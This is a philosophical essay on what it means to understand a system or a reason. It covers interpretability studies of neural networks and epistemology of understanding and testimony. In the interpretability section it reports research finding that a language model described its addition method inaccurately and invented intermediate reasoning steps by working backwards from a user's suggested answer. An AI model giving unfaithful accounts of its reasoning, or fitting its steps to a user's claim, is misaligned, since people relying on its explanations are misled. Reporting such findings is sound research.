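All that survives is the limited claim already granted to designers, that they understand a thing as far as it follows their plan.

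## Understanding something one did not build

Isaac Newton did not make the solar system, but he understood a good deal about how it works. In his *Principia* (1687) he explained the planets' oval orbits by a pull from the sun that weakens with the square of the distance. Anyone who grasps the theory can say what would change if the sun were different. If the sun were four times as massive, a planet at the earth's distance would have a year half as long. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used the theory to calculate the position of an unknown planet from small irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. If this counts as understanding a system, the claim that one must make a system to understand it is false as it stands.

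Vico would have denied that Newton's account of the planets counts as understanding, because Newton did not make them. Most people who like Feynman's motto would not want to say this about Newton. They can reply that the astronomer builds a model of the solar system, out of brass wheels, equations or computer code. Floridi's version of the principle allows this reply, because he counts simulating and modelling as building.

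The reply saves the claim by requiring only that people could build something that behaves like the system, not that they built the system itself. But Newton calculated that the moon's orbit slowly turns at only about half the observed rate, and nobody got the rate right until Alexis Clairaut did in 1749. It would be harsh to conclude that Newton did not understand the moon's motion at all. Since understanding comes in degrees, the claim should be that people understand a system only as far as they could build something that behaves like it.

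Even then, building has no special role in the claim. An astronomer can build a working model because she understands how the planets move, and she may have learnt that from a book. As with Feynman's test, building a model that works does not prove that she understands. In the second century Ptolemy made a model that put the earth at the centre and had each planet move on a small circle whose centre moved around a larger one. Astronomers used his model to predict the positions of the planets tolerably well for more than a thousand years, but they could not have used it to work out how long a year would be around a heavier sun.

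### Working back from behaviour

The solar system is unusually easy to understand from outside because the sun is so much heavier than everything else that each planet moves almost as if the other planets were not there. Most systems have many parts that affect one another strongly, and often we can see only what the whole system does.

Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, argued in his book *Vehicles* (1984) that it is easier to invent a mechanism than to infer one from behaviour. His examples are imaginary carts with two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. Each sensor speeds up one motor. If each wire runs to the motor on its own side, a light on the left speeds up the left wheel, so the cart turns right, away from the light. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the light and speeds up as it gets closer. In passages reproduced in University of Sussex lecture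 notes, Braitenberg jokes that an observer would call the first cart a coward and the second aggressive, but the inventor knows that they differ only in their wiring.

Braitenberg gave two reasons for the difference in difficulty. The first is that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can be certain which one is inside the box without opening it (this passage appears in Swarthmore's *Braitenberg Vehicles*, 2007, a student exercise based on the book). The second is that working back from behaviour takes longer because it involves a search, whereas someone who starts with the mechanism only has to follow the consequences. He added that observers tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity.

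His argument seems right about people who see only behaviour, but anyone who reads a cart's wiring diagram has the same advantage as its inventor. Even with the diagram, working out what the wiring will do can be hard. Braitenberg admitted that his vehicles often did more than he had planned. In a later cart, a motor slows down again once the stimulus gets too strong, and he told readers they would struggle to imagine everything this cart might do. Thompson had the full wiring of his evolved circuit and still could not explain it.

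### Opening the box

Looking inside a system may not help people who don't know what to look for. Yuri Lazebnik (2002), who studied cell death, made this point in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* by imagining how his fellow biologists would try to repair a broken transistor radio. They would obtain many identical working radios, sort the hundred or so components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher would find that removing a certain wire stops the music, and then discover that the wire matters because it connects the aerial. Another would show that the radio can work without that aerial because it has a second one made of graphite. Someone else would find the switch between the two.

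After this work the biologists could replace a burnt-out part. They could do little if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because a mistuned part looks the same as before and has the same connections. A trained repairman could fix the radio, and Lazebnik thought the difference was language. Engineers draw circuits by fixed rules and record the quantities that matter, so they can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen. The story is satire, and Lazebnik chose a device for which a good diagram was sure to exist. But the repairman did not build the radio either, so he must have come to understand it some other way.

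In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a real version of the experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had stripped the casing from a chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. This allowed a simulation exact enough to run old video games, in which the state of every transistor could be seen. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the behaviours of an animal, and the transistors as its neurons.

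Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording applied this method by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games when disabled. By the usual reasoning, one might call a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

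The name would be wrong because no transistor in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Each one belongs to a small circuit that does a simple job, such as adding binary digits, for any program that needs it. If Donkey Kong needs that job to start and the other two games do not, the experiment links the transistor to Donkey Kong. With a different choice of games, it could have linked the same transistor to something else. Donkey Kong does depend on the transistor, but as with the indispensable genes of the minimal cell, the experiment shows none of the steps between the part and its effect.

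Other standard methods did little better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although they had no direct connection with it. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains, and they think disabling transistors would have taught them more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation.

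Their experiment also shows how little understanding it can take to build something that behaves like a system. The simulation matches the chip transistor by transistor, but even with a complete record of its activity, the methods produced no satisfying explanation. Many people understand the 6502, though almost none of them helped build it. Engineering students learn how such a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and adds two numbers, and how groups of transistors do each of these jobs.

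### A network that adds on a circle

The 6502 has a textbook explanation because people designed it. Nobody designs the inner workings of a trained network, but researchers have fully explained at least one small example. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get almost all the other pairs right.

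The researchers had trained the network themselves, but this told them only that it had found some general method. To find out which, they had to study the finished weights, as anyone else could have done. The method works as follows:

1. The network places each number on a circle, rather like the hours on a clock. It turns the number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and represents it by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). It does this for five main values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
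2. It adds the angles of the two numbers by combining their sines and cosines: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because they simply go past a full turn.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it turns back by the angle of *c* and computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
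4. It adds these values across the five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

With only one frequency, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. When the frequency *k* is 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1, because 14 × 8 is one short of 113. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

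Nanda and colleagues then tested this explanation by altering the network. Its loss rose sharply when they removed any of the five frequencies from its output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with short formulas in sines and cosines without reducing its accuracy. The other 79 units had no good formula of this kind. The analysis also took a great deal of manual work, even though the network was tiny and had a single task.

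Because they knew the method, the researchers could measure how well the network did with the five frequencies alone. They found that the circular method had taken shape well before the sudden success on new pairs, though the scores had not revealed it. They still could not have predicted when that success would come.

The explanation has since proved useful for other networks. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a network that generates images of the answers adds by the same trigonometric identities. Multiplication seemed to be an exception, because networks trained to multiply appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to analysing the networks with frequencies suited to addition. As with Lazebnik's radio, the researchers needed a better description more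 than more data. With remainders after division by 7, for example, the powers of 3 give every remainder except 0, so each of these remainders can be labelled by its exponent. Since 3² gives 2 and 3³ gives 6, one can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents and looking up 3⁵, which gives 5, the remainder of 12. Once the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network turns out to use only a few frequencies and to multiply by adding on a circle.

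One cannot tell from a correct answer which method produced it. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms for the same additions, as Braitenberg's argument would suggest.

### Inside a language model

Nobody has explained a whole large language model in this way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, one prompt at a time. They trained a substitute for part of the model that was easier to interpret. It had 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. For each prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and checked the result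 by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

The model studied in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly, much as a person might use a memorised table. On the second path, one feature becomes active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers that end in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It probably learnt this explanation from people's descriptions of addition, separately from learning to add. The explanation is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but it does not describe how the model reached it.

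Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating it, much as the small network adds on a circle. It is unclear whether the models differ or the two teams have described different parts of similar mechanisms.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these successful cases, which are the ones they chose to present, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Their method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, without explaining why.

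In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied the part of a model's activity that the model can put into words. They looked for patterns that make particular words more likely later in the text, and called the set of these patterns J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a single pattern in J-space can serve many purposes. When the pattern for France is active, for example, the model can give the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked J-space, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more advanced abilities.

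This also means J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, so even a complete explanation of J-space would leave most of the model unexplained. Neither project gives a percentage for how much of a large model people now understand, but the share is clearly small.

Some of the rest may be impossible to describe in human terms. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers might locate a pattern, switch it on and off, and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents. They note that a network's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. But the same is true of anything that varies continuously, such as the tides, and they grant that only experiments can show whether real models use properties that have no finite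 description. The multiplying networks also seemed hard to interpret until someone tried the right frequencies.

### What can replace building

What people learn by intervening in a system they did not build depends on the question they ask. Jonas and Kording mostly learnt whether a game would still start. Lindsey and colleagues tested a more specific idea. When they gave the model "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin", and the tracing suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Many explanations are compatible with a change that merely breaks something, but far fewer predict a switch from one particular answer to another.

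People can test an explanation by predicting new cases even when they cannot alter the system, as Le Verrier did with Neptune. Lindsey and colleagues also tested an explanation by prediction. They asked the model for a cosine it could not calculate, and included an answer that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The tracing suggested that the model was inventing its intermediate steps by working backwards from the user's answer. If so, changing the suggested answer should change the steps. When they changed it, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. Such predictions are better evidence when the new case differs from the ones that inspired the explanation, since Ptolemy's followers could also predict cases similar to those they had already seen.

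Reconstruction comes closest to building. Barbara Webb and her colleagues built robots that find their way to a male cricket's song, as female crickets do. Dawson (2010), in *From Bricks To Brains*, describes a version with only four artificial neurons, in which a sound on one side makes the robot turn that way. Biologists had generally assumed that crickets need a separate mechanism to analyse the song. The robot had none, but because of the timing of its neurons, it too followed a song less well when the rhythm was wrong and could pick one song out of several. Webb and her colleague concluded that much of the evidence for a separate mechanism could not rule out a simpler one. They did not show that crickets have the robot's circuit, since other circuits could behave the same way.

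A stricter test is to reconstruct one part and put it into the original system. Jonas and Kording suggest that we understand a region of the brain when we can describe what it does accurately enough to replace it with an artificial part. Nanda and colleagues did this when they replaced most of the units in their network's middle layer with formulas. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out how a network adds six-digit numbers, then copied its parts into a larger network. The larger network learnt to subtract and used the copied circuits for both addition and subtraction. But they copied the weights themselves, which can succeed without understanding, as copying the bacterium's genome did. Formulas derived from an explanation are a better test, because they are unlikely to work unless the explanation is at least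 roughly right.

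## What grasping a reason adds to knowing it

A whole number is divisible by 9 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 9. Nora, Omar and Priya all use this test to show that 738 is divisible by 9, since 7 + 3 + 8 = 18. Nora knows only the rule. Omar can also repeat the reason his teacher gave, that 10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9. Priya can use that reason to work out that in base 8, where the columns stand for ones, eights and sixty-fours, the same test would detect divisibility by 7.

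She reasons that 10 is 9 + 1 and 100 is 99 + 1, so

738 = 7 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 8 = (7 × 99 + 3 × 9) + (7 + 3 + 8).

The first bracket is a multiple of 9 whatever the digits are, so the number leaves the same remainder as its digit sum when divided by 9. The argument relies only on 10 being one more than a multiple of 9. Since 8 is 7 + 1 and 64 is 63 + 1, the same argument works for 7 in base 8. For example, the base-8 numeral 25 means 2 × 8 + 5 = 21, and its digits add up to 7.

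All three have access to the solution and would do equally well at picking out multiples of 9. Nora clearly lacks the reason, because nobody has told her what it is. Omar knows the reason, so it is harder to say what Priya has that he lacks.

### Knowing the cause

The oldest answer is that people understand why something is so when they know its cause. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm traces this view back at least to Aristotle and defends a version of it. In its simplest form, the view is that a person understands why *p* if she knows that *p* because of *q*.

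In Duncan Pritchard's counterexample, a young child asks why his house burned down, and his father, who knows, tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child believes his father, who is a reliable source, so he seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why the house burned down. Omar seems to be in the same position with his remainder.

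Grimm replies that there are two ways to know a cause. The child may simply accept the sentence, or he may see how the fire depended on the wiring and so realise that there would have been no fire if the wires had been sound. Only the second is understanding. Grimm compares the first to trusting a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293. Someone who does this knows a necessary truth but does not see why it has to be true. Telling them that it is *necessarily* true only gives them another sentence to accept.

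The remainder of 10 does not cause anything the way faulty wiring causes a fire, so Grimm uses "cause" for every kind of dependence. Mathematics is still awkward for him, because his account depends on what would happen if things were different, and 10 could not have left a different remainder. The base-8 question avoids this problem by changing the base, which people can choose, without changing the arithmetic.

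Pritchard could object that even a child who sees that there would have been no fire if the wires had not been faulty does not know what about them started it. Grimm accepts this, but thinks the child merely understands less than the fire chief. A cook who knows that chopping onions makes her eyes water has some understanding of why they water. A chemist who knows that sulphur compounds are responsible understands more, and can predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. If the cook understood nothing because she lacked the chemistry, the chemist might understand nothing because he lacked some deeper physics, and hardly anyone would understand anything.

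Grimm is probably right that understanding comes in degrees, but he sets the minimum very low. Anyone who knows what "because" means can turn "it burned down because of faulty wiring" into "it wouldn't have burned down with good wiring". Omar can likewise say that the test might fail if 10 left some other remainder. We learn more about someone's understanding by asking questions that the original sentence does not answer, such as whether switching off the electricity at the mains would have prevented the fire, or what the test detects in base 8.

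Kareem Khalifa, a philosopher of science, also treats understanding why as knowledge of an explanation. According to Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, he takes grasping to involve the ability to evaluate explanations reliably. Omar does badly by this standard. If his teacher had said that the test works because 9 is odd, he would have repeated that instead. Priya would have noticed that 7 is odd too, and that the digits of 16 add up to 7, but 16 is not divisible by 7.

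### Being able to use the reason

Alison Hills thinks that a person who grasps a reason has it under her control, and she spells this out as a set of abilities. Applied to the digit test, someone who understands why it works can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it works;
2. explain why it works in her own words;
3. conclude that it works from the information that 10 leaves remainder 1 on division by 9;
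4. draw a similar conclusion from similar information, for example that the test detects 7 in base 8 because 8 leaves remainder 1 on division by 7;
5. give the right reason when told that the test works;
6. give the right reason in a similar case, for example when told that the test also detects divisibility by 3.

Omar manages the fifth, and may seem to manage the second until someone asks him to rephrase the reason. Pritchard's child can also name the cause when asked, but could not say whether a frayed lamp cord was dangerous.

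The list turns the vague idea of grasp into abilities that one can test, but much depends on which cases count as similar. A case tests whether someone has grasped a reason only if the likely wrong reasons would lead to a different answer. Nora can apply her rule to numbers she has never seen, such as 5,283, without any idea why it works. A new number does not test her grasp of the reason, because the reason is the same for every number. The base-8 question is better, but a pupil who thinks that the test works because 9 is the largest digit would also correctly answer 7, the largest digit in base 8. He would get stuck on the sixth ability, because in base 10 the test also detects 3, which is not the largest digit. Priya can explain this, since 10 also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3.

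### Seeing how things hang together

Other philosophers start from larger bodies of information. Linda Zagzebski describes understanding as grasping how parts relate to other parts and perhaps to the whole, and Catherine Elgin says that someone who understands an event must grasp how the truths about it are related. Jonathan Kvanvig's 2003 account, as Grimm (2015) presents it in *Understanding and Transparency*, requires that a person's picture of the subject be accurate, that she grasp how its elements are related, and that she see nothing wrong with her evidence.

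On this view, Omar may know every fact that Priya knows without having connected them. He knows that the 7 in 738 stands for seven hundreds, that 10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9, and that the digits add up to 18. Priya sees how these facts fit together, so she also sees that any rearrangement of the digits, such as 378 or 873, must be divisible by 9 too. Pritchard's child similarly hasn't connected wires, heat and fire.

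Zagzebski also claims that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands", because one can see the connections one grasps in one's own mind. If so, Priya could tell that she understands just by reflecting. This may be right about concepts, but it does not seem right about events in the world. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, describes someone who finds a warm refrigerator, sees that the cord is unplugged, and concludes that this is why it stopped. In fact a short circuit stopped it, and somebody pulled the plug afterwards for fear of fire. The explanation is coherent and feels like understanding, but it is wrong, and reflection alone would not reveal this.

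### The Tortoise's notebook

Omar may need more than additional facts. His teacher could tell him that 100 also leaves remainder 1, that every number therefore leaves the same remainder as its digit sum, and even that the second statement follows from the first. He could memorize all this and still be unable to use it.

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* suggests why. Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, was also a logician, and he published this short dialogue in the journal *Mind* in 1895. The Tortoise picks three steps out of a proof by Euclid and asks Achilles to write them in his notebook:

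- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So those two sides are equal to each other.

In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to make him accept it. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as well, and asks why he should accept Z on the basis of A, B and C. Achilles needs a premise D to cover that step, and E to cover the next. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

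Nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. Paul Boghossian, as Grimm recounts, takes it to show that accepting the premises of an argument is different from seeing how the conclusion follows from them. Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, thought that learning to infer "is learning to do something". This supports Hills, because the Tortoise has every statement he could need but lacks an ability.

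But ordinary knowledge requires the same ability. Nora makes an inference every time she applies her rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Khalifa considers the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial", and that Emily Sullivan thinks even knowing that a traffic light is red requires an ability to respond to changes in the world. The dialogue therefore shows that grasping a reason is more than believing one more statement, but not that it is more than knowledge.

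The difference between knowing a reason and grasping it matters to anyone who receives a solution with its reasons written out, because the reader still has to make each step of the reasoning, however many reasons are given. Whether a speaker can get a listener to make those steps is a separate dispute.

### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

Pritchard's example of the child is the usual argument that understanding is more than knowledge. Hannon points out that the example shows at most that one type of understanding differs from one type of knowledge, the type that consists in accepting a true sentence for good reason. Grimm can agree and add that seeing how one thing depends on another is a different type of knowledge.

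A second argument relies on cases in which someone understands something without knowing it. Finnur Dellsén imagines a pupil who has failed every assignment this year. She then encounters geometry for the first time and, without help, finds a correct proof of Pythagoras's theorem. The proof seems no different to her from her earlier attempts, which were all wrong, so she has good reason to think it is wrong too. Dellsén concludes that she understands the theorem but is not justified in believing it, and so does not know it.

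Hannon replies that her grasp of how the theorem follows is what justifies her belief, and that she does not also need to know that she has grasped it. This may be enough for her to know the theorem, but it doesn't help her tell this attempt from the failed ones, so she would still be wise to ask someone to check the proof. The harbour master was in the opposite position, having confirmed the tide table without knowing what moves the water. Someone with a correct solution can still lack either confirmation that it is correct or an understanding of why it is.

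Ordinary language gives some support to those who think that understanding is knowledge. "I understand why the house burned down, but I don't know why" sounds wrong, as Hills admits, although she thinks there is another explanation for this. The dispute makes little difference to how one would test Omar, because Grimm, Khalifa and Hills would all ask him questions he had not prepared for. It could affect how one would teach him, since someone who thinks understanding is an ability will expect him to need practice as well as information. Philosophers may not have to settle the dispute by intuition alone. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, argue that theories of understanding have consequences for how people should reason in order to understand, and that researchers can compare these with studies of how people do reason.

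### Understanding by luck

In Kvanvig's best-known case, a reader picks up a history of the Comanche and reads why they dominated the southern plains of North America. Suppose the reason was their superior horsemanship. The book is accurate, but she chose it by chance, and the other books within reach are full of errors. Many philosophers would say that she does not know why the Comanche dominated the plains, because she could so easily have believed something false. Kvanvig argues that she does understand why, because the explanation she believes is true and she sees how it fits together. If he is right, a person can understand something even when luck prevents her from knowing it, so understanding cannot be a kind of knowledge.

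Grimm replies that the case combines two kinds of luck. In the first, the book is accurate only by chance, for instance because its author made everything up and happened to be right. The author then does not understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, and it is hard to see how a reader could come to understand it from him. In the second, the author is a careful historian whose book happens to be among bad ones. The reader may well understand, but she also seems to know. Grimm supports this with an example from John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a book at random and only one book correctly gives Vienna as the capital of Austria. Asked which child knows the capital, most people would choose the one who picked that book. Grimm concludes that knowledge and understanding "sway together".

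Pritchard and Hills take a position in between. They hold that a person who relies on the one good source among many bad ones can gain understanding but not knowledge. Pritchard denies that anyone can understand through a story that is true by accident. Kvanvig later said he might have to add a reliability requirement, which he called a minor revision. Grimm thinks it would be a major one, because a person could no longer tell whether she understood just by examining her own mind.

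Hannon describes an experiment in which Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2018) compared people's judgements of knowledge and understanding. Participants read about Becky, who sees a blacksmith's hammer strike a chestnut just as it bursts, and concludes that the hammer burst it. In one version she is right in the normal way, and in another she is wrong because the hot anvil burst it. In a third, heat usually bursts the chestnuts, but she happens to be watching on the one occasion when the hammer does. In the last, she is hallucinating, and her hallucination happens to match reality. Each participant read one version and judged either whether Becky knew or whether she understood. The ratings did not differ significantly in any version. This counts against Kvanvig's claim that people naturally separate the two. However, failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and the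 experiment measured how people apply the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the experimental support for lucky understanding as mixed.

Someone who has a correct solution depends less on its source if they can check the explanation themselves. Suppose Priya found hers in a book whose author had guessed. She can see that 99 is a multiple of 9 and go through each step on paper, so the author's guessing no longer matters. Omar can't do this and still depends on his source. The Comanche reader also depends on hers, because she can't work out whether the Comanche really were better riders just by thinking about the explanation. Many solutions combine claims that can be checked by reasoning with claims that can't. An engineer may follow every step in the calculations for a bridge and still have to trust whoever measured the strength of the steel.

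### Understanding through falsehoods

Nearly everyone agrees that someone who is wrong about what caused a fire does not understand why it happened. It is less clear that understanding a whole subject requires true beliefs. Kvanvig allows some false beliefs about minor matters, but requires the central ones to be true. Elgin thinks this is too strict. Copernicus believed that the earth travels round the sun in a circle, when its path is closer to an ellipse. This belief was central to his theory, but he understood the motion of the planets better than Ptolemy's followers did. Elgin also gives the example of a seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes. The child is slightly wrong about the ancestor, but understands more than someone who thinks that humans did not evolve.

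Scientists even use statements they know to be false. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the law helps explain how real gases behave. Zagzebski goes further and suggests that a falsehood may sometimes help people understand something better than the truth would. When people work out how fast objects fall in a vacuum, they usually ignore the gravity of everything except the earth, and the full truth would be too complicated for most purposes.

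The usual reply is that scientists who use the gas law do not believe that molecules are like this, but treat the law as true for a particular purpose and reach true conclusions with it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a scientist who took the law literally would understand gases less well. This reply seems right about idealisations, but it doesn't work for Copernicus, who believed in his circles. More plausibly, he understood as much as the true parts of his theory could explain. He could explain that Mars sometimes appears to move backwards in the sky because the earth overtakes it, since this explanation does not depend on the exact shape of the orbits. But his circles misled him about why a planet speeds up and slows down.

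Omar's teacher could use a falsehood of this kind to help him, by telling him to pretend, when dividing by 9, that every ten and every hundred is a one. This turns 738 into 18, which leaves the same remainder. If Omar sees that the pretence preserves only the remainder, and that it works because 10 is one more than 9, he can use the same idea in base 8. If he takes it literally, he may decide that 36 is odd because 3 + 6 = 9. A simplified explanation can therefore give someone a real understanding of a correct solution, as long as they know which conclusions it does not support.

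## Whether understanding can be passed on by explanation

Omar's teacher understands why the digit test works and has told him the reason, but Omar still does not understand it. The teacher may have explained it badly, but some philosophers think that telling alone could never have been enough. Linda Zagzebski, quoted in Malfatti's *On Understanding and Testimony* (2019), holds that one person cannot give understanding to another except indirectly, in that a good teacher can sometimes "recreate the conditions that produce understanding".

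Philosophers use the word "testimony" for cases in which one person says something and another believes it on their word. Testimony can clearly pass on knowledge. A traveller who asks a reliable clerk when the last train leaves, and believes the answer, knows when it leaves. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, uses "pessimists" for people who deny that testimony can pass on understanding in the same way, and "optimists" for people who think it can. Much of the pessimists' case rests on the kind of abilities that Alison Hills lists:

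1. Understanding why something is so consists at least partly in abilities, such as drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.
2. Nobody acquires an ability just by taking someone's word for something.
3. So nobody comes to understand why something is so just by taking someone's word for it.

Malfatti compares this to learning backstroke. A beginner sitting beside the pool may follow and believe everything the instructor says, but she will not be able to swim until she gets in and practises.

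### Can words give someone an ability?

The first premise must be that understanding *consists* in abilities, because the argument would fail if understanding only required them. Hazlett points out that knowing that helium is lighter than air requires the concept of helium, and he assumes that testimony can't supply concepts. But people who already have the concept can still learn the fact by being told.

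Hazlett rejects the premise because he thinks the abilities are effects of understanding. He holds that someone can predict what a cut in carbon emissions would do because she understands why the climate is warming. But this does not show that the ability is separate from the understanding. A person can lift a heavy suitcase because she is strong, even though being strong consists largely in being able to lift such things. If the abilities were only effects, someone could in principle understand why the digit test works and be unable to use the reason at all, and it is hard to see how that person would differ from Omar.

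His objection to the second premise is more convincing. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to test meat by touch. If you lightly touch your thumb with your index finger and press the muscle below the thumb, it feels like rare meat. Adding the middle finger makes the muscle feel like medium-rare meat, and so on up to the little finger for well done. Someone who hears this can test a steak correctly at the first attempt.

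The cook can do this because she could already press things and compare how firm they feel. Pépin only has to tell her what to compare. The beginner at the pool has no comparable skills to combine. So whether words can give someone an ability depends on what that person can already do, and the same seems true of understanding.

Kenneth Boyd defends a limited optimism on these grounds. According to Malfatti, he divides understanding into information and grasp, and argues that a hearer's background knowledge sometimes supplies the grasp automatically. Suppose a neighbour phones to say that your pillow is in shreds because the dog got at it. You know what dogs do to pillows, so you understand at once. Similarly, a mathematician may only need to hear "10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9" to see why the digit test works, although Omar heard the same sentence and did not see why.

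A pessimist can reply that the neighbour passed on only the information and that you did the grasping yourself. But a hearer has to do some work to gain knowledge too. Hazlett notes that the hearer must have the right concepts, figure out what the speaker means, and judge whether to trust them. So passing on understanding seems to differ from passing on knowledge only in degree.

The dispute also depends on what it means to "transmit" understanding. Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, criticised the arguments for pessimism and defended a liberal notion of transmission. Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, objected that she had given no positive argument that transmission happens. The pessimists are right about Omar if transmitting understanding means producing it through belief alone. But if it only requires that a speaker's words regularly lead suitable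 hearers to understand, transmission happens every day. Either way, we need to know what makes a hearer suitable.

### What the hearer must already have

The hearer must at least understand the words of the explanation. Malfatti suggests that the child whose house burned down may not know what "faulty wiring" means. If so, we don't need a special failure of grasp to explain why the child doesn't understand.

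She also discusses a case from Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers in which an angel tells Newton in a dream that gravity is not a force but an effect of the curvature of space-time. Newton trusts the angel completely. But he lacks the concept of space-time and the mathematics that goes with it, so he can't infer anything from this and understands gravity no better than before.

A hearer may have all the concepts an explanation uses and still hold beliefs that keep her from understanding it. Suppose a pupil learns from her teacher that Louis XVI was beheaded in 1793 because a court sentenced him to death, but she firmly believes that he was an absolute monarch and the source of all law. She can say why he died, but she can't see how any court could have tried him. She needs to learn that the revolutionaries had abolished the monarchy the year before, and then revise her beliefs about his position.

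For Malfatti, understanding a fact means fitting it into what one already believes, so that it could have been expected, contradicts none of one's other beliefs, and connects with other things one knows about the subject. This explains why knowledge is usually easier to pass on than understanding. The pupil can add the date of the execution to her beliefs without changing any of the others, but she has to rearrange many of them to understand the execution. Fit is not enough for understanding, since a false explanation may fit someone's other false beliefs perfectly, and Malfatti accepts that her account needs strengthening on this point.

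### Explanations as instructions

Hazlett argues that pessimists have too simple a picture of testimony, in which a speaker states something and a hearer believes it. Speakers also tell stories, show people things and explain. He mentions that someone can describe the layout of a town by giving directions for driving through it. Omar's teacher could explain the digit test in the same form:

1. Take 738, and think of it as seven hundreds, three tens and eight ones.
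2. Split every hundred into 99 and 1, and every ten into 9 and 1.
3. Put the 99s and the 9s aside, since they are all multiples of 9.
4. Count what is left.

Omar finds that he has 7 + 3 + 8 ones left. He has made the inference himself instead of being told the result. The teacher can then ask him to do the same with the eights and sixty-fours of base 8.

If explanations work like this, they are instructions for rebuilding a piece of reasoning in one's own mind, and both sides of the dispute are partly right. The pessimists are right that Omar had to work through the steps himself, but he didn't have to discover them.

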